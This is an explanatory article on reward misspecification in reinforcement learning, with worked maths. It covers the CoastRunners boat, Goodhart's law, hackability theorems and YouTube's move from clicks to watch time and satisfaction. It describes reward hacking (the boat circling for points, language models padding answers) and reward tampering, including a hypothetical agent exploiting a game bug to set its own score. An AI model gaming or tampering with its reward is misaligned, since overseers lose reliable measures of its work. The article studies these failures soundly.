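# Reward misspecification in deployed reinforcement learning: how agents exploit clicks, speed and sensor readings

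## What is reward misspecification, and where is reinforcement learning in use?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward in total. Reward misspecification occurs when the reward differs from what the program's designers want in a way that can change which behaviour scores best. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei of OpenAI, describes a much-cited case in which the company trained a program to play CoastRunners, a motorboat-racing video game.

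In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, players earn points by hitting targets along the course, not directly for progress around it. Most players think the goal is to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats, and OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect this well enough when it included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games. The trained boat found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets just as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, it scored on average 20 per cent higher than human players, and higher than is possible by completing the course normally.

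The standard vocabulary fits the boat easily. The agent is the program that steers. At each time step *t* it is in a state *s*, which covers the boat's position, the other boats and the targets then standing, and it takes an action *a*, such as a turn to the left. Its learned rule for choosing actions is its policy. The reward function *r* gives a number for each situation and action, here the points scored. Training pushes the policy towards a higher discounted return:

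$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t, a_t)$$

The discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less, and engineers choose it to fit the task. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, reports a value of 0.5 per day for a system that ranks new products on the Chinese shopping site Taobao, so a reward three days away counts for an eighth as much as the same reward today. For Meta's ad bidding, the value is 0.9998 per minute, so a reward a day away keeps about three quarters of its weight.

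A calculation with invented numbers shows why circling in the lagoon gives a higher return than finishing the race. Let the discount factor γ be 0.99. A boat that circles for ever and takes three points every ten steps has a return of 3/(1 − γ¹⁰), or about 31. A boat that follows the course, takes one point every ten steps for twenty targets and then crosses the line has a return of about 9. A reward 200 steps away counts for only 13 per cent of its value, so the designers would have to add a bonus of more than 166 points at the line to make finishing the better policy.

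The true objective is what the designers want, whether or not anyone can measure it. In this case, it was a fast finish. The proxy reward is the measurable quantity that training uses in its place, which here was the score. Clark and Amodei thought such substitutions were hard to avoid because it is often difficult or infeasible to capture exactly what an agent should do, and they added that proxies often work well.

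DeepMind (2020) altered the story when it used the boat to illustrate reward shaping, the practice of rewarding an agent for intermediate steps so that it learns a task more easily. It described the points for targets as rewards of this kind. In OpenAI's account, nobody had added these points. They were the game's own score, and the mistake was using that score without checking what it would favour.

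### Faults in the reward and faults elsewhere

Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, locate such a mistake by separating the ideal specification (what the designer wants), the design specification (what the designer builds into the system) and the revealed specification (what the system does in use). In their thought experiment, a designer wants a robot to move a mug to a new place within a certain time without breaking anything, but the robot's formula only rewards distance from other objects and penalises slowness and wrong placement. Reward misspecification is a gap between the ideal and the design specification, and it exists before training begins.

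Reward hacking is behaviour that raises the proxy reward while failing or harming the true objective, as the circling boat did. Researchers have formally defined when a proxy makes this possible. A misspecified reward need not lead to hacking if the agent never finds the behaviour that exploits the gap between the proxy and the true objective during training, and researchers can sometimes measure that gap without training an agent on the proxy. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) studies reward models, networks that predict human judgements and supply the reward when developers train a language model. Verbosity and similar surface features correlated on average at +0.36 with the preferences of the trained reward models and at −0.12 with those of people. A language model trained on such a reward can hack it by padding its answers to score better.

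Reward tampering is a form of reward hacking that interferes with the process that measures or computes the reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes it from gaming a reward function. The boat gamed its score without altering the scoring program. Tampering would mean changing that program or corrupting the information that reaches it. For example, some versions of Super Mario contain a bug that allows a particular sequence of moves to run arbitrary code from inside the game. The paper describes a hypothetical agent that could use this bug to set its own score.

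An ordinary software bug can produce equally strange behaviour from a sound design. In one of the training runs behind *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), a code change flipped the sign of the reward, so the language model learned to write what people rated worst. This alone would usually have produced incoherent text, but the bug also flipped the sign of the penalty that kept the model close to natural language, and the output stayed fluent. The researchers had told their raters to give sexually explicit text very low marks, and the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the opening text was innocuous. The researchers had chosen the reward they intended, but the program computed its opposite. Correcting the code fixes that kind of fault, whereas the scoring code in CoastRunners already worked as written.

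In goal misgeneralisation, by contrast, the reward is correct but the agent learns the wrong goal from it. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes agents trained in CoinRun, a simulated platform game that gives 10 points for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end. Placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a simulation in which an agent learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When it was paired with a guide that visited them in the wrong order, the agent kept following the guide, though it could observe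 its own reward falling further below zero.

A fair way to tell reward misspecification from goal misgeneralisation is to check how much reward the agent collects while it fails. The boat collected a high reward, while the coin agent collected a low one. A better reward function would have helped the boat but not the coin agent, which needed more varied training. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that both problems can occur in the same system, when designers write an imperfect reward and the agent then generalises badly from it. The paper also treats tampering as a kind of goal misgeneralisation, whereas Everitt and colleagues treat it as a problem of the reward process. Everitt and colleagues' classification fits this test better, because successful tampering raises the reward that the agent receives.

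### What "deployed" can mean

Writers on these failures use the word "deployed" loosely, for at least three situations that support quite different conclusions.

Facebook's notification system is fully deployed. As Rawat describes it, a policy trained on the company's Horizon platform decides whether to send or drop each candidate notification. The company retrains the policy daily on the data its decisions generate, so people's reactions today shape the policy they get tomorrow. Such a system can provide evidence of how a reward affects real users, including loops in which the policy changes the people whose behaviour then trains it. Attributing an effect to the reward requires a controlled comparison, in which some users get the new policy and others keep the old one. Even then, the operator usually holds the logs and chooses which outcome to compare. If it compares the proxy, the new policy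 can succeed in the test and still fail to meet the true objective.

Other policies, such as OpenAI's 2022 language model InstructGPT, finish learning before release. OpenAI collected human comparisons of answers, fitted a reward model to them, trained the language model to score well on that reward model, and then offered the result to customers. Rawat counts this as reinforcement learning at training time, because users afterwards interact with an ordinary model producing text. Such a case can show that a habit learned from a faulty reward reached the public. If the developer compares the model before and after the reinforcement-learning step, the comparison can also show that the step caused the habit. The case cannot show that users' reactions fed back into the reward, because learning ended before release.

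CoastRunners is one of the research simulations that people cite as warnings. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near-harms from AI, lists the experiment's timing as "Post-deployment", perhaps partly because OpenAI's title includes the words "in the wild", but no customer ever used the agent. A simulation can still establish that the mechanism is real, because one clear instance is enough, the proxy and the true objective are both visible, and anyone with the set-up can repeat the experiment. It cannot show how often the same thing happens in products or how much harm it does there.

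### Where reinforcement learning runs

Reinforcement learning has fewer confirmed uses outside the laboratory than the volume of research suggests. In a March 2026 survey, Rawat found that field applications were rare and seldom well documented, and that many papers described as "real-world" report only simulations or tests on historical data. He left games and robots to other reviews. The systems below come from his survey.

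| Use | System | What the reward counts | When the learning happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notifications | Facebook, on Horizon | Interactions and activity, less a charge for sending | Daily, on data from live users |
| Advertising | Meta's bidding controller | Value of the auctions that a campaign wins | Beforehand, on logs of about 200,000 campaigns |
| Stock control | DeepStock, at Alibaba's Tmall | Time out of stock and time that goods sit in store, both as losses | About every six weeks, on the latest 90 days |
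| Video compression | MuZero-RC, on part of YouTube's traffic | A win or loss against the agent's own past results on data limit and picture quality | Beforehand, on 20,000 videos |
| Language models | OpenAI's InstructGPT | The reward model's score, less a penalty for drifting from an earlier version | Before release |
| Building cooling | BCOOLER, at two commercial sites | Energy used, as a loss | Daily, on all data collected so far |

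DeepStock managed replenishment for all of Tmall's more than 100,000 products in October 2025. The reports on Horizon date from 2019, and those on InstructGPT and BCOOLER from 2022. Companies seldom announce that they have retired a system, so these three may no longer be in use.

Every reward in the table is a proxy, and some of the designers made the trade-offs explicit. Alibaba weighted its two losses so that cutting time out of stock by one percentage point was worth about as much as cutting time in store by two days. In the cooling trial, a reward that counted only energy would be highest with the chillers off, so the engineers made comfort a constraint rather than part of the reward. The agent discards any setting whose predicted effect, plus a margin for uncertainty, would breach a limit, and it hands control back to the old controller when no safe setting remains. In live tests of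 about three months at each site, it saved 9 and 13 per cent of the cooling plant's energy. Rawat finds that nearly all deployments are similarly narrow, with the learner adjusting one component inside a system that the firm already trusts. Meta releases only a couple of dozen tuned numbers, because a slightly worse bidding policy could lose millions of dollars within hours.

Language models are now the most familiar products of reinforcement learning. OpenAI applied the InstructGPT training method to ChatGPT in November 2022. Developers have since extended reinforcement learning beyond human preferences to reasoning and programming, where an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests, can supply the reward. Bista's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers reasoning models alongside the classical algorithms. Most coding assistants are trained before release, but Cursor,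 which makes a programming editor, also trains on the reactions of live users.

Researchers use games mainly to test algorithms. DeepMind's MuZero matched the earlier AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi without being given the rules, and the video compressor in the table is descended from it. Much robot learning also takes place in simulation. TD-MPC2, a method for controlling movement, was tested on 104 simulated tasks, including walking with dog-like and humanoid bodies. Such results show what an algorithm can learn, but a physical robot with real cameras and worn joints may do worse.

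Many recommender systems use supervised prediction instead of reinforcement learning. A model learns from past records how likely a person is to click on an item, or how long that person will watch, and a fixed rule then sorts the items by the estimate. Where companies have added reinforcement learning, it tends to work alongside such predictors. Taobao blends the reinforcement learner's score with a conventional click prediction, and YouTube's reinforcement learner only nominated videos for a separate model to rank.

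The proxy problem also affects supervised recommenders, because it comes from the choice of what to maximise. Rudner and Toner treat "reward function" and "loss function" as roughly equivalent. Training maximises a reward or minimises a loss, and in both cases somebody has to specify a measurable proxy for the aim. On social media the proxy is commonly engagement, which includes clicks, time on the site and similar behaviour. Rudner and Toner observe that disinformation and extremist material appear to be highly engaging for certain users, so a model built to keep people active will learn to serve it. Their other example is a tool Amazon developed to rate job applicants by their likeness to people it had hired before. The tool marked down CVs containing words such as "women's". It is unclear how far Amazon used it.

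Reinforcement learning credits actions for their delayed effects. A click predictor estimates the response to one item at a time, whereas an agent trained on the discounted return can also earn reward from an action that changes what a person does next week. Harm from a supervised recommender is therefore good evidence against using engagement as a proxy, but it does not show whether an agent would learn to change its users to increase their engagement.

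## Why does optimisation find the gap between the reward and the intention?

A training algorithm reinforces whatever behaviour scores well and has no way to detect faults in its reward. A behaviour can score well because it serves the true objective or because the reward is higher than it should be. A longer search finds more behaviours of both kinds, and the score alone does not distinguish them.

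Economists ran into this problem before machine-learning researchers did. Charles Goodhart, writing in 1975 about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Goodhart's law is now usually stated more loosely, as the claim that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, argue that the name covers at least four mechanisms, which often occur together.

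Regressional Goodhart occurs whenever a proxy contains some error, because selecting for high scores also selects for errors that raise the score. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of a team that drafts basketball players on height alone. Its recruits will probably be better than average, but not as good as their height suggests. In extremal Goodhart, the highest scores lie outside the range in which anyone observed the link between proxy and goal. For instance, a wind gauge may read too low once the wind exceeds the gauge's design limit, so the same reading no longer predicts the same damage.

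Causal Goodhart occurs when acting on a system breaks the link between the measure and the goal. A planner may use a model of wind speeds to site windmills, but enough windmills will slow the wind and invalidate the model. In adversarial Goodhart, other people break the link by pursuing their own goals. The usual example is a historically doubtful anecdote in which British officials in colonial India offered a bounty for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it.

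Selection alone can produce the regressional and extremal forms. The causal form requires an intervention, and a reinforcement-learning agent intervenes at every step. The circling boat in CoastRunners looks mainly extremal, because a high score presumably went with good racing among people trying to race, and the boat's policy was far outside anything they did. Reward tampering matches a causal case that Manheim and Garrabrant call metric manipulation, in which a teacher changes pupils' marks without affecting what they have learned.

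When language models pad their answers, this can be another causal case, according to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Length may correlate with quality only because informative answers tend to be long, so adding length alone does not improve an answer. The researchers did not expect adversarial effects in their experiments because their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy on purpose, and they warned that their results might not hold for more capable models.

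### Picking the best of a thousand

For a simple example of the regressional case, suppose a designer chooses among 1,000 candidate policies. Each has a quality *Q* and a measurement error *E*, drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The designer sees only the proxy score, *Q* + *E*, and chooses the policy with the highest score.

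The scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The largest of 1,000 standard normal draws is on average about 3.24, so the winner's expected score is 3.24 × 1.41, or about 4.6. Quality and error have the same variance, so on average each contributes half of the winner's score, or about 2.3. A designer who could observe quality directly would have picked a winner with an expected quality of about 3.24.

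The winner's quality falls short of its score, but it is still far better than a random candidate, and a longer search would find a better one. *Embedded Agency* describes this as probably the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat, because the designer can use Bayes' rule to allow for the luck. Here that means halving every score, which corrects the forecast of the winner's quality but leaves the ranking unchanged. The designer therefore picks the same candidate and still misses the extra 0.95 of quality that a perfect measure would have found, which is why Manheim and Garrabrant can call the effect unavoidable.

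For the true objective to fall, the example needs another assumption, and the simplest is that whatever produces the error also does harm. Suppose the errors come from features such as padding or sensational titles, which do little harm in small amounts and much more in large ones. Let a candidate's true value be its quality minus half the square of its error, treating errors in either direction as equally harmful for simplicity.

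| Number of candidates | Winner's proxy score | Winner's quality | Winner's true value if errors are costly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | −0.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | −2.7 |

When errors are harmful, choosing the best of ten beats choosing at random, but choosing the best of 1,000 is worse than choosing at random. Checking the proxy's correlation with the true value before the search would have given little warning, because it is +0.58 across all candidates, compared with +0.71 when errors are harmless. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the frequency of very large errors determines whether over-optimisation is merely useless or harmful.

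### When can a higher reward mean a worse result?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked which proxies rule out such harm altogether. Write *J*₁(π) for the expected return of a policy π under the proxy, and *J*₂(π) for its expected return under the true reward. The two rewards are hackable if some pair of policies π and π′ satisfies

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

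A proxy reward and the true reward are hackable if moving from some policy π to another policy π′ would raise the proxy return and lower the true one. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are unhackable, and raising the proxy return can never lower the true return.

In one thought experiment, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that assigns 1 each to the attic and the bedroom and 0 to the kitchen is unhackable, although it omits a third of what the owner wants. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. Whether rounding makes a proxy hackable depends on the true values. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that assigns 1 to each is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same proxy is hackable, because it ranks the attic and bedroom together,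 worth 2.5, above the kitchen alone.

These results assume that the robot chooses among eight fixed plans, and they can change if it is allowed to randomise. For example, under the proxy that pays for the attic and the bedroom, cleaning only the attic scores 1, and its true value to the owner is also 1. Always cleaning the kitchen, and cleaning the attic with 50% probability, scores only 0.5 on average but has an average true value of 1.5, so the proxy now ranks the worse plan higher.

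Skalse and colleagues prove that, in any environment with finitely many states and actions, a proxy reward is hackable over the set of all stochastic policies, with two exceptions. The first is a proxy that ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, which leaves no gap to exploit. The second is when either reward is constant, meaning that every policy earns the same return under it, which gives an agent nothing to learn from.

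The proof relies on the return being a sum of the policy's visit counts, each multiplied by the reward for that state and action. The visit count for a state and action is the discounted number of times the policy takes that action in that state. So if an agent tosses a weighted coin at the start to decide which of two policies to follow, its expected return is the average of the two policies' returns, weighted by the coin's probabilities.

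Suppose a non-constant proxy reward and a non-constant true reward are unhackable. Some policy must then be best under both, and some policy worst under both. If the agent chooses randomly between these two policies, both returns rise steadily as the chance of choosing the best one goes from 0 to 1. Now suppose another policy has the same proxy return as the mixture with a 30 per cent chance of the best policy, but the same true return as the mixture with a 60 per cent chance. The 45 per cent mixture then has a higher proxy return than this policy but a lower true return, which contradicts the assumption that the rewards are unhackable. Every policy must therefore match the same mixture under both rewards, so both rewards rank all policies identically.

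An agent whose policy depends only on the current state cannot toss a coin at the start and remember the result, so the paper uses a geometric argument for such agents. Small changes to the action probabilities can move the visit counts in every available direction. Unless the two rewards agree, some direction raises the return under one reward and lowers it under the other.

Considering only policies that are nearly optimal under the proxy, or only those that act almost deterministically, does not make the proxy unhackable, because each set still contains a continuous range of policies. A finite list does help, because for any true reward and any finite list containing at least two policies with different visit counts, some unhackable proxy exists that is neither constant nor a copy of the true ranking. The theorem does not guarantee that the designer's own proxy is one of these, and a neural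 network with adjustable weights ranges over a continuum of policies. The finite case is closer to a company comparing a handful of finished versions before release.

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is strict. A proxy counts as hackable if it ranks a single pair of policies wrongly, however small the difference and however unlikely training is to reach them. The definition also covers policies that do great good but score badly on the proxy, such as a dishwashing agent that solves climate change, even though training on the proxy is very unlikely to find them. In earlier experiments they cite, hand-built proxies led to hacking in five of nine settings. Calling a proxy hackable therefore means that its designer has no guarantee of safety, not that hacking will occur.

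### What happens to the things a reward leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) identifies conditions under which optimisation is certain to do harm. In its model, the state of the world is a list of attributes, and a person wants more of each. Resources are too limited to provide a lot of every attribute, and the proxy rewards only some of them.

Their illustration is an imagined recommender with four attributes: advertising revenue *A*, quality of engagement *B*, diversity of content *C* and community well-being *D*. The true objective is their sum. Users' limited attention and the limited space on the screen impose a budget:

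$$A^2 + B^2 + C^2 + D^2 \le 100$$

The designers reward only *A* and *B*. Revenue is easy to measure, while well-being is extremely hard.

In an invented example, *A* and *B* start at 1 and *C* and *D* start at 7, which uses the whole budget and gives a total of 16. Giving up a little diversity at this point frees enough budget for seven times as much revenue, which raises both the proxy and the true objective. The gains shrink as the attributes become more equal. When all four reach 5, the total is 20, the highest possible, and giving up a little diversity frees only enough budget for the same amount of revenue.

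The proxy gives diversity no weight, so further trades still raise the proxy and the optimiser continues. When *A* and *B* reach 7 and *C* and *D* fall to 1, the total is back to 16, and each further small trade gains only a seventh as much revenue as it loses in diversity. If no attribute can fall below zero, the process ends with *A* and *B* at about 7.1, *C* and *D* at zero, and a total of 14.1.

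Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that whenever the optimisation settles, every attribute the reward omits is at its minimum. Otherwise the optimiser could lower one slightly, use the freed budget to raise a rewarded one and score higher. They also show that the loss can be arbitrarily large when at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough and pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. This typically holds when each further unit of an attribute adds less value or uses more of the budget than the last.

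The argument also assumes that the attributes compete for the same resources, that the optimiser approaches the highest possible proxy value, and that the proxy stays fixed. Competition is the assumption most open to doubt in a particular product. If revenue and well-being rose together, leaving well-being out of the reward would not drive it down.

A proxy that includes every attribute can still lead to a poor result. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) takes up Neth's criticism that the 2020 model considers only proxies with missing attributes, and studies proxies that include every attribute but with the wrong trade-offs between them. In the recommender example, a proxy that weights *A* and *B* seven times as heavily as *C* and *D* has its maximum at 7, 7, 1 and 1, which brings the total back to 16. A proxy that weights *A* and *B* only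 twice as heavily ends with a total of about 19, so a moderate error in the weights does little harm here.

Cross and colleagues prove that for every outcome in which no attribute can rise without another falling, some proxy of this kind leads to it. In one of their thought experiments, a restaurant's agent values both meals served and customer satisfaction, yet gives up satisfaction entirely to serve more meals. In another, two railway switches have four possible settings. The agent agrees with people about three of them but gives its highest value to the fourth, which causes a crash. The results show that bad proxies exist but, as the researchers state, not how likely training is to produce one.

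Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose that a person inspect the state at regular intervals and then keep the proxy, replace it or switch the agent off. An agent that can waste resources might destroy a great deal of diversity for a tiny gain in revenue, so the only safe response is to switch it off at once and gain nothing. If the agent wastes nothing, the person can reward the attributes that currently yield the most value per unit of budget. In the example, these are *A* and *B* at the start, and the person stops the agent when all four attributes reach 5.

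Each stage then improves the true objective, provided that the agent changes the world slowly enough for the person to react and does not obstruct the updates. The procedure can still stall before it reaches the best state. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that it reaches that state if the agent also holds every unmentioned attribute constant, but they expect that to be hard to achieve in practice.

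Somebody also has to judge how much diversity and well-being remain in order to know when to switch proxies. Well-being is hard to measure, which is one reason to leave it out of the reward. Updating still has an advantage, because an occasional rough judgement of well-being is easier to obtain than a number for every recommendation.

### How much of this carries over to real training?

Real training stops short of the optimum, so the worst outcomes in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model need not occur. But the harm can begin well before the optimum. In the recommender example, every step after the attributes even out at 5 makes the outcome worse, although the proxy keeps rising. The theorems cannot show whether a given training run will stop before or after such a turning point.

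*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar pattern in language models. Early in training, higher proxy scores go with better answers. Stronger optimisation then causes extremal Goodhart, in which the model is pushed towards outputs that were rare in the evaluator's training data, where superficial features can dominate the score.

The starting point of training also matters. The hackability theorem covers all policies, but a training run visits only a few of them. A language model that already writes sensible text starts far from most of the bad policies, and a penalty for drifting from the earlier model helps keep it there. However, Skalse and colleagues warn that simple behaviours with low proxy reward and high true reward may appear early in training. Developers may then trust the proxy, only for the true reward to fall as optimisation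 continues.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies the opposite extreme, an agent that knows its environment and fully maximises a fixed proxy based only on outcomes. It proves that, under certain conditions, a safe proxy must contain an enormous amount of information about the designer's wishes. The amount grows with the number of bits needed to identify one safe outcome, multiplied by the number of alternative outcomes needed in case that one is unattainable. For a coding agent, the paper suggests terabytes for each outcome and perhaps millions or billions of outcomes.

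Their main theorem assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. This assumption fits reward models poorly, because they are meant to generalise from examples. The researchers extend the theorem to allow perfect generalisation within groups of outcomes but none between groups, and they leave more realistic forms of generalisation to later work.

The same paper also gives a reason to use imperfect rewards. Under a mild condition, Marklund and colleagues prove what they call Goldilocks' Law, which states that however little information the designer can provide, optimising some proxy to a limited degree does better than the best policy chosen without any information. The theorem does not specify when to stop optimising. They also note that most known cases of reward hacking are benign, and that designers can typically fix them by changing the objective.

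A result below the optimum may still be an improvement, and even a harmful result need not be catastrophic. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), the same researchers separate these cases with two reference values. The baseline value *V*<sub>0</sub> is what would happen if nobody deployed the agent. The orthogonal value *V*<sub>⊥</sub> is the value of a course of events unrelated to what people want. Performance *V* is η-catastrophic, for η between 0 and 1, if

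$$V \le \eta V_{\perp} + (1-\eta)V_0$$

In their small grid simulation, the baseline is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0, so a result of 3.9 has lost half of the difference between them. The definition replaces one from an early version of their other paper. The earlier definition relied on what a highly capable agent would achieve with an unrelated goal, and they later judged it unsuitable because it depended on facts about the environment that were not obvious.

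By this standard, the circling boat does not fall below the baseline, because nobody was worse off than if OpenAI had never trained it. The recommender in the example does fall below its baseline. If its total would have stayed at 16 without optimisation, and a world unrelated to anyone's wishes is worth 0, then its final total of 14.1 is about 12 per cent of the way from the baseline to 0. Finding the baseline for a deployed recommender requires a controlled comparison.

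## How did rewarding clicks produce clickbait, and what replaced clicks?

Suppose a recommender is choosing between two videos about the same tennis match. One has an honest title, draws 50 clicks per 1,000 showings and satisfies 80 per cent of the people who click. The other has a misleading title, draws 120 clicks per 1,000 showings and satisfies 20 per cent. If each click earns a reward of 1, the misleading title earns 120 and the honest one 50, so training favours the misleading title. Yet the misleading title satisfies only 24 viewers and disappoints 96, while the honest one satisfies 40 and disappoints 10. Collecting more clicks would not correct the mistake, because the click counts are already accurate and the reward does not depend on anything that happens after the click.

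Clickbait also depends on the people who make the videos, since a recommender can only select from what exists. If a tenth of the available videos have misleading titles, the recommender can raise their share of showings to almost all without anyone writing a new title. But creators also respond to whatever earns views. With the numbers above, a misleading title brings 2.4 times as many clicks from the same number of showings, which would tempt a creator even if the recommender chose videos at random. A recommender that learns from clicks increases the temptation by also showing the misleading title more often. The creators' response is an example of adversarial Goodhart, as in the story of the cobra breeders.

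### From clicks to watch time

In a post for creators, *Why We Focus on Watch Time*, YouTube said it had designed its search and suggested-video features to drive views, which rewarded videos that attracted clicks over those that kept people watching. It gave "cleavage thumbnails" as an example. This is evidence of a faulty measure in a deployed system, but YouTube's accounts of the period do not mention reinforcement learning.

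In a 2021 post for YouTube, Cristos Goodrow, the company's vice-president of engineering, illustrated the problem with rewarding clicks. He described a viewer who wants Wimbledon highlights and clicks on one video after another, only to find a fan in a bedroom talking about the match. When YouTube added watch time to its recommendations in 2012, views immediately fell by 20 per cent. According to the post for creators, total watch time rose immediately.

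The fall in views shows that the two measures favoured noticeably different videos. Views also fall when people watch one long video instead of several short ones, so the drop of a fifth does not measure the share of views that had gone to clickbait.

To see how watch time changes the tennis example, suppose both videos last five minutes. Satisfied viewers watch for four minutes, and disappointed ones leave after half a minute. Another creator stretches the same highlights to 20 minutes under an honest title. People who click stay for six minutes on average, waiting for the good part, and 40 per cent of them are satisfied in the end.

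| Video | Clicks per 1,000 showings | Minutes watched | Satisfied viewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest title, 5 minutes | 50 | 165 | 40 |
| Misleading title, 5 minutes | 120 | 144 | 24 |
| Honest title, padded to 20 minutes | 50 | 300 | 20 |

Ranking by watch time puts the honest short video above the misleading one, as YouTube intended. It also puts the padded video first, even though that video satisfies the fewest people.

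Creators adapted to the new measure too. YouTube had heard from some who lengthened their videos to collect more watch time, and from others who shortened theirs so that viewers would watch a larger share. It warned both groups that these tactics might backfire. Viewers may abandon a video that drags on, and a high share watched did not by itself earn a video more showings, because the system was optimising the length of the whole viewing session.

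Watch time and the share of a video watched can rank the same videos differently. Search Engine Journal gives the example of a viewer who watches 2.5 minutes of a five-minute video (50 per cent) and three minutes of a ten-minute one (30 per cent). The longer video ranks higher on watch time but lower on the share watched. YouTube's data suggest that people tend to be more satisfied when they watch a larger share, but the company says the better measure varies by viewer and by video.

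Goodrow conceded that "not all watchtime is equal", recalling that he had stayed up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language. YouTube therefore began asking viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and it counts time spent on a video as "valued watchtime" only if the viewer gives it four or five. Since few people answer, a model predicts the ratings everyone else would have given. According to a YouTube spokeswoman cited by Fortune (2019), the company changed its recommendation algorithm in 2016 to "focus on satisfaction", which it judged by surveys, shares, likes and dislikes.

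None of these measures fully replaced the earlier ones. Goodrow still listed clicks among the signals in use in 2021, and more recent Search Engine Journal coverage describes click-through rate and watch time as important alongside satisfaction.

### A reinforcement learner at YouTube

Chen, Beutel and colleagues (2019), in *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System*, described a reinforcement learner that YouTube used to nominate videos from a catalogue of millions. A separate model then ranked its suggestions alongside those of many other nominators. A neural network summarised each person's history as a state, and the policy used that state to assign every video a probability. The learner received no reward when the person did not click a recommended video. For other responses, it received a reward that reflected "different user activities". The return was the sum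 of these rewards over the next 4 to 10 hours.

REINFORCE is an algorithm from 1992 that makes an action more likely in proportion to the reward that followed it. Chen and colleagues could not let a half-trained policy loose on users to gather data, so they trained it on the logs of earlier recommenders. Their update adds up the following term over the logged recommendations:

$$\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\beta(a_t \mid s_t)}\; R_t\; \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

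Here *R*<sub>t</sub> is the discounted reward that followed recommending video *a*<sub>t</sub> to a user in state *s*<sub>t</sub>. The factor after it is the direction to move the network's parameters θ to make that video more likely in that state. The fraction at the front corrects for the data having come from earlier recommenders. It divides the new policy's probability of choosing the video by β, the earlier recommenders' probability of choosing it, so a video they seldom showed counts for more each time it appears in the logs.

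Suppose the earlier recommender in the tennis example showed the misleading title only 10 per cent of the time, and the reward counts clicks. Without the correction, the new policy would show each title in proportion to its past frequency times its reward. With 0.9 × 50 for the honest title and 0.1 × 120 for the misleading one, it would choose the misleading title 21 per cent of the time. With the correction, it would choose the misleading title every time, so the better algorithm produces more clickbait because it is better at maximizing a faulty reward.

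The same correction is valuable when the reward is right. Chen and colleagues simulated ten items worth 1 to 10 points, with an earlier policy that favoured the worst items and averaged 4 points. A learner without the correction reached 5.5 points, while one with it learned to choose the best item every time and earned 10.

In a live test on YouTube, the correction nearly tripled the share of nominations that went to videos outside the most-nominated group. Watch time did not change significantly, but people viewed 0.53 per cent more videos, which the researchers took as a sign of greater enjoyment. This is weak evidence, because YouTube had already given views less weight as a measure after finding that people click on videos they do not enjoy.

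A further adjustment accounts for users seeing a page of videos instead of one. It multiplies each update by *K*(1 − π)<sup>*K*−1</sup>, where π is the policy's current probability for the video and *K* was 16 in production. The multiplier is close to 16 for a video that the policy almost never picks, about 3.3 at a probability of 10 per cent and practically zero at 50 per cent. Training therefore stops raising the probability of a video that is already likely to appear on the page, which leaves room for others. The adjustment raised viewing time by 0.85 per cent and lowered the number of videos viewed by 0.16 per cent. Rawat notes that gains from successive tests cannot be added together, because each improved version became the control for the next test.

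In all these tests, the experimental and control groups used the same reward. The results therefore show that the learner became better at raising viewing time, but not whether its reward suited the viewers. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) extends the off-policy correction from single recommendations to sequences of them.

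### Using satisfaction as the reward

Researchers at Google next changed the reward itself. Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues presented the idea in a 2021 workshop paper, *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction in a REINFORCE Recommender*, and later published a revised version as *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction*. They built on the learner of Chen and colleagues and worked on a large, unnamed commercial platform.

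The researchers first examined more than two million interactions for which users had answered a satisfaction survey. People who gave higher ratings had typically watched or read a larger share of the item. But people who had finished the same share gave widely different ratings, so behaviour alone was a poor guide to how satisfied they were.

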